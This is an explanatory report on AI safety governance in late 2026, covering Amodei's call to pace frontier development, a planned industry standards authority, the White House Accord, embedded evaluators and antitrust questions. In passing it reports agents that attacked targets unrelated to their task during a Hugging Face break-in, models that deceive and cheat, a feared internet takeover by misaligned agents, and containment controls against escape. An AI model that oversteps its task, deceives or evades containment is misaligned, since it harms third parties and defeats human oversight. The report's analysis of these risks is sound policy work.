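Thirty days is also too short for the laboratory studies of biological risk that Anthropic had tried, so a review would have to rely mostly on quick tests, which the company had found inconclusive. Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body eventually to have private ones, so that companies could not tune their models to the questions. He expected developers to see frontier status as prestigious. That may be optimistic once the status makes review compulsory, because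 a company near the threshold might prefer its model to score slightly worse to avoid review.

### The statements of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he wrote, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

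Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 researchers had models that could deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he believed an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

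His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its staff, systems and training methods. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

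The other leaders responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had taken over the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

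These replies were a notable change for companies that had raced one another for years, but they did not commit anyone to a particular speed. None of the four had defined how to measure the pace of progress or how much slower it should be. In the game that Askell and colleagues described, each company needs to see whether its rivals are cooperating, and Amodei's evaluators could supply that information. The evaluators would have to be inside every company, though, because a developer that slowed down alone would learn nothing about its rivals.

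Slowing development also addresses risks that a release norm cannot. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so a review 30 days before release might have come too late to prevent them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a version of Hassabis's idea. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

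The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

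The change removed an important part of the model Hassabis had chosen. A private authority would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and government supervision unless Congress or a regulator later provided them.

李 lists four tasks for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before their developers deploy them, and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors and the organisations that employ them.

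Incident reporting would do the most to keep developers from each discovering the same harms separately, if companies had to tell other developers within days what had failed and how to check for the same fault. A rule requiring only a yearly public summary would be much less useful. The Authority has not yet said which kind of rule it would write, or whether developers outside it would receive the warnings.

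A shared body could also have several laboratories check each test, which might expose unfair grading of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic found in their 2025 exercise.

Much remained undecided in the September reports:

| Matter | What the reports described |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | No stated powers |
| Membership | No agreed rules on who may join or must join |
| Definition of a frontier model | The Authority would set the threshold |
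| Who runs the tests | The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself |
| Division of work with the government | No agreed boundary with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some leading models. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated testing and wanted the Authority to add more evaluations. Two sets of tests could catch different faults if the testers worked independently. But if a model passed the industry's test and failed the government's, that could create a dispute like the one over Fable 5, unless the two bodies had agreed beforehand which result would be decisive.

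The group was also considering people for the Authority's senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Few people understand these models well, so an authority that wanted expert advisers would probably have to manage some conflicts of interest rather than avoid them all.

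No report of a launch appears to have followed, so in early December the Authority was apparently still a plan.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a federal standards body, but they signed this agreement on safety controls. It created no new regulatory requirements, which presumably made it easier for them to accept.

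It calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company should make its own assessment of the controls.
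4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to catch a failure in the one before. Suppose a company's monitoring system is supposed to stop test agents from reaching the internet, but an engineer has switched it off. The internal team should notice. If its managers play the problem down, the outside auditor can report it directly to the board committee, bypassing the staff responsible for launching the model. Few earlier pledges had allowed this.

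None of the layers sets a level of risk that would stop a release. A company with excellent controls could use them to find that its model was dangerous and still release it. The accord also has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

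On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the promises. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the audit standards are due, and possibly before the Authority has begun certifying auditors.

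The content of those standards will matter more than the dates. An AI auditor could confirm that a company has a containment policy, or could try to break out of the company's test network. The first approach resembles Responsible Care, whose auditors checked chemical companies' management systems. The second would show whether the policy works, but a company paying for the audit may prefer the first, which is cheaper.

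In the accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that later endorsed ten principles for responsible AI. The principles began with a meeting that King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland.

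### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had usually been given access to a finished model shortly before release, through a connection the developer controlled. Amodei wanted them to work inside the company, where they could examine training, internal use and the company's account of its own safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

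Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information, and it can ask for a delay in publication but not impose one. An evaluator that depends on OpenAI for access may still find it hard to refuse.

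METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close rivals are can also make a race more dangerous. But the redactions mean that the public must trust METR's judgement about evidence that was not published.

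Even so, the arrangement improves on a company reporting on itself. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, and it could publish conclusions Anthropic disliked. It found, for example, that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, could not close a plant either, but it could report one to a regulator with the power to do so. An AI evaluator that found a model too dangerous to release would have no equivalent body to report it to, unless the company had agreed beforehand to act on the finding or the government used an emergency power.

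In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. He also wanted the law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, the overall pace of development, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers that agree on when to release models, or how fast to improve them, risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. Three days after the September statements, Hovenkamp (2026) examined this problem in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* and distinguished a bare promise to hold back from membership of a properly run standards organisation.

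If the leading developers agreed not to release a better model for six months, lawyers would call the agreement naked, because it would limit competition without producing anything useful in return, such as a safety test. Hovenkamp thought such an agreement was unlikely to work because federal courts had generally not supported naked agreements to restrain innovation, though he conceded that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome their objections.

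He argues that competitors who can set the rate of innovation together will choose the most profitable rate, which is almost certainly slower than the best one for the public. Each company could sell its current model for longer before paying to train the next. It would save this money whether or not the danger was real, so its willingness to slow down proves neither that it is acting for safety nor that the danger is invented.

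Courts treat genuine standard-setting much more leniently. The Supreme Court first approved it in 1925, in a case about maple flooring, and became highly suspicious of it in the 1960s. Judges now apply the rule of reason, which means examining a standard's effect on competition. A challenger must show that the organisation that set the standard has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. An organisation that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the case depends on how it behaves.

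Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer challenged a sanitation organisation that had rejected its design for commercial refrigerators. The court upheld the standard, which gave manufacturers objective requirements they could read before selling a product and gave states criteria for their own safety rules. A challenger had to show discrimination in favour of its competitors, or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

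An AI body could use the same approach by publishing a test of whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, applying it to every developer and letting outsiders appeal. Its members could agree not to deploy a model that failed, since Hovenkamp notes that participants in a standards organisation may agree not to use products it has found unsafe. Insurers sometimes join such organisations and refuse to insure products that fall short, which could make a private standard costly to ignore. These measures would delay a model because of evidence about that model, whereas a six-month truce delays safe and unsafe models alike.

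Two cases show how competitors can abuse the process. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Fire Protection Association's building code. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic pipe failed 394 to 390. They won without proving that plastic was dangerous. Hovenkamp adds that the association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust action, and plastic pipe came into wide use.

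In *Hydrolevel*, people from one company used false statements to get part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to disapprove a competitor's valve. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, although it was a non-profit and had not sought to benefit from the exclusion. A standards body therefore has its own reason to check who writes its rulings and whose products they affect.

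The hardest case for an AI authority might be a rule that frontier developers must keep their weights private. Such a rule would shut out companies whose business is publishing weights and help those that sell hosted models, but it could also have a real safety purpose. A court would probably ask whether the body had evidence about the marginal risk, considered less restrictive rules and allowed open-weight developers to take part. If the three founding companies wrote the rule alone, the case would look much more like *Allied Tube*.

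Government supervision can also protect an industry body's rules from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge of them. The draft plan for federal oversight might have led to similar protection for AI, depending on what Congress enacted. An authority without that oversight is subject to ordinary antitrust law.

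### Whether companies need an exemption

An antitrust exemption for sharing safety information would reassure company lawyers without letting companies agree more generally not to compete. Congress created a similar exemption for computer security in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats but did not permit price-fixing. An AI version might cover jailbreaks, incident reports and the results of dangerous-capability tests, but not prices, launch dates or customers. The Frontier Model Forum had asked for clearer legal protection of this kind in May.

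ABC News reported that Altman thought OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But Amodei had called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

Both can be right because they were describing different activities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared jailbreaks since 2025 without a new law, and Hovenkamp's analysis gives no reason to think that an open, well-run testing standard would normally be illegal. A joint limit on the rate of progress is much riskier legally. An exemption for sharing information would not make such a limit lawful, so companies that want a limit would need a broader exemption or a government order. The narrow exemption would still be useful if lawyers were delaying urgent warnings, but a company could also cite legal uncertainty to justify keeping quiet about an embarrassing failure.

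### Critics of the companies' plans

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere had drafted shared principles with OpenAI in 2022, so it did not oppose cooperation in principle.

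A rule that treats every developer equally may still hurt smaller ones. If reviewing one model costs $10 million, that is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent for a company with $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect many small companies, but not one that built a leading model cheaply, and large companies would have most reason to fear that competitor.

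According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the Authority's first round of evaluations, but could come under its standards later if their models crossed the threshold. Leaving them out at first spares them an early burden, but the rules could be finished, and written around hosted models, before they are included. Hassabis had proposed board seats for open-source representatives, and keeping that proposal would be a simple safeguard against this.

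Karpf (2026) raised a different objection to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which agreed that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A uniform slowdown would tend to preserve its lead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar charge. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, or reveal their proposal as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

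Sacks's test is too simple, because a company that slowed down alone might lose business without reducing the total risk, as Anthropic had argued in February. By a fairer standard, a company acting for safety should accept tests that could stop its own releases, let outsiders publish unwelcome results and give excluded rivals a way to challenge the rules. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets the second condition. The September plans for the Authority were too vague to judge against the other two.

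Some people doubted that a new organisation would achieve much, even with good intentions. Stan reported that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. The Forum, the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments came before the Authority, and none had an outside body that could punish a company for breaking its promises.

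None of the new American arrangements included Chinese developers. Amodei acknowledged that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. If that lead is four to seven months, as UK tests of the hacking ability of open-weight models suggested, a one-year pause would exceed it, though a 30-day review would not. Voluntary restraint among American companies therefore cannot by itself provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

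He thought the most achievable global agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a limit on self-improving AI. The White House had made some progress by November, when he praised its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments could use a hotline to pass on an urgent warning, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights.

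### State laws and bills in Congress

State laws bind large developers whether or not they join a voluntary body. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

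These duties affect releases mainly by making careless ones harder to hide. California, for example, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. A company that would be embarrassed by the report might delay the launch and improve its safeguards. But these rules do not require a state official's approval before release.

The three bills in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

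| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Planned | Common tests before release, with no stated power to stop one |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Controls and audits, with no threshold for release |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force or due to start in 2027 | Disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, later audits |
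| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government could block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block release |

The MONITOR Act would change the default most clearly, because developers could not release a model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues said this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. A written licensing system would at least give developers published criteria, which Anthropic had lacked in June. But if an understaffed regulator were slow to decide, the delay would block a release just as a refusal would. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would both rely on independent verification organisations, so the auditors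 that companies are now hiring could later become part of a system set up by law.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. It is the only one of the three described as covering internal use, the stage at which the summer's agents were already causing harm. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities, which would avoid the antitrust problem because the government would set the limit rather than a group of competitors. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so they would pay for some of the risk they now pass on to others.

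The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, or until July 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027. In the meantime, the government could stop a dangerous release but might again have to decide without a finished standard for what counts as dangerous.
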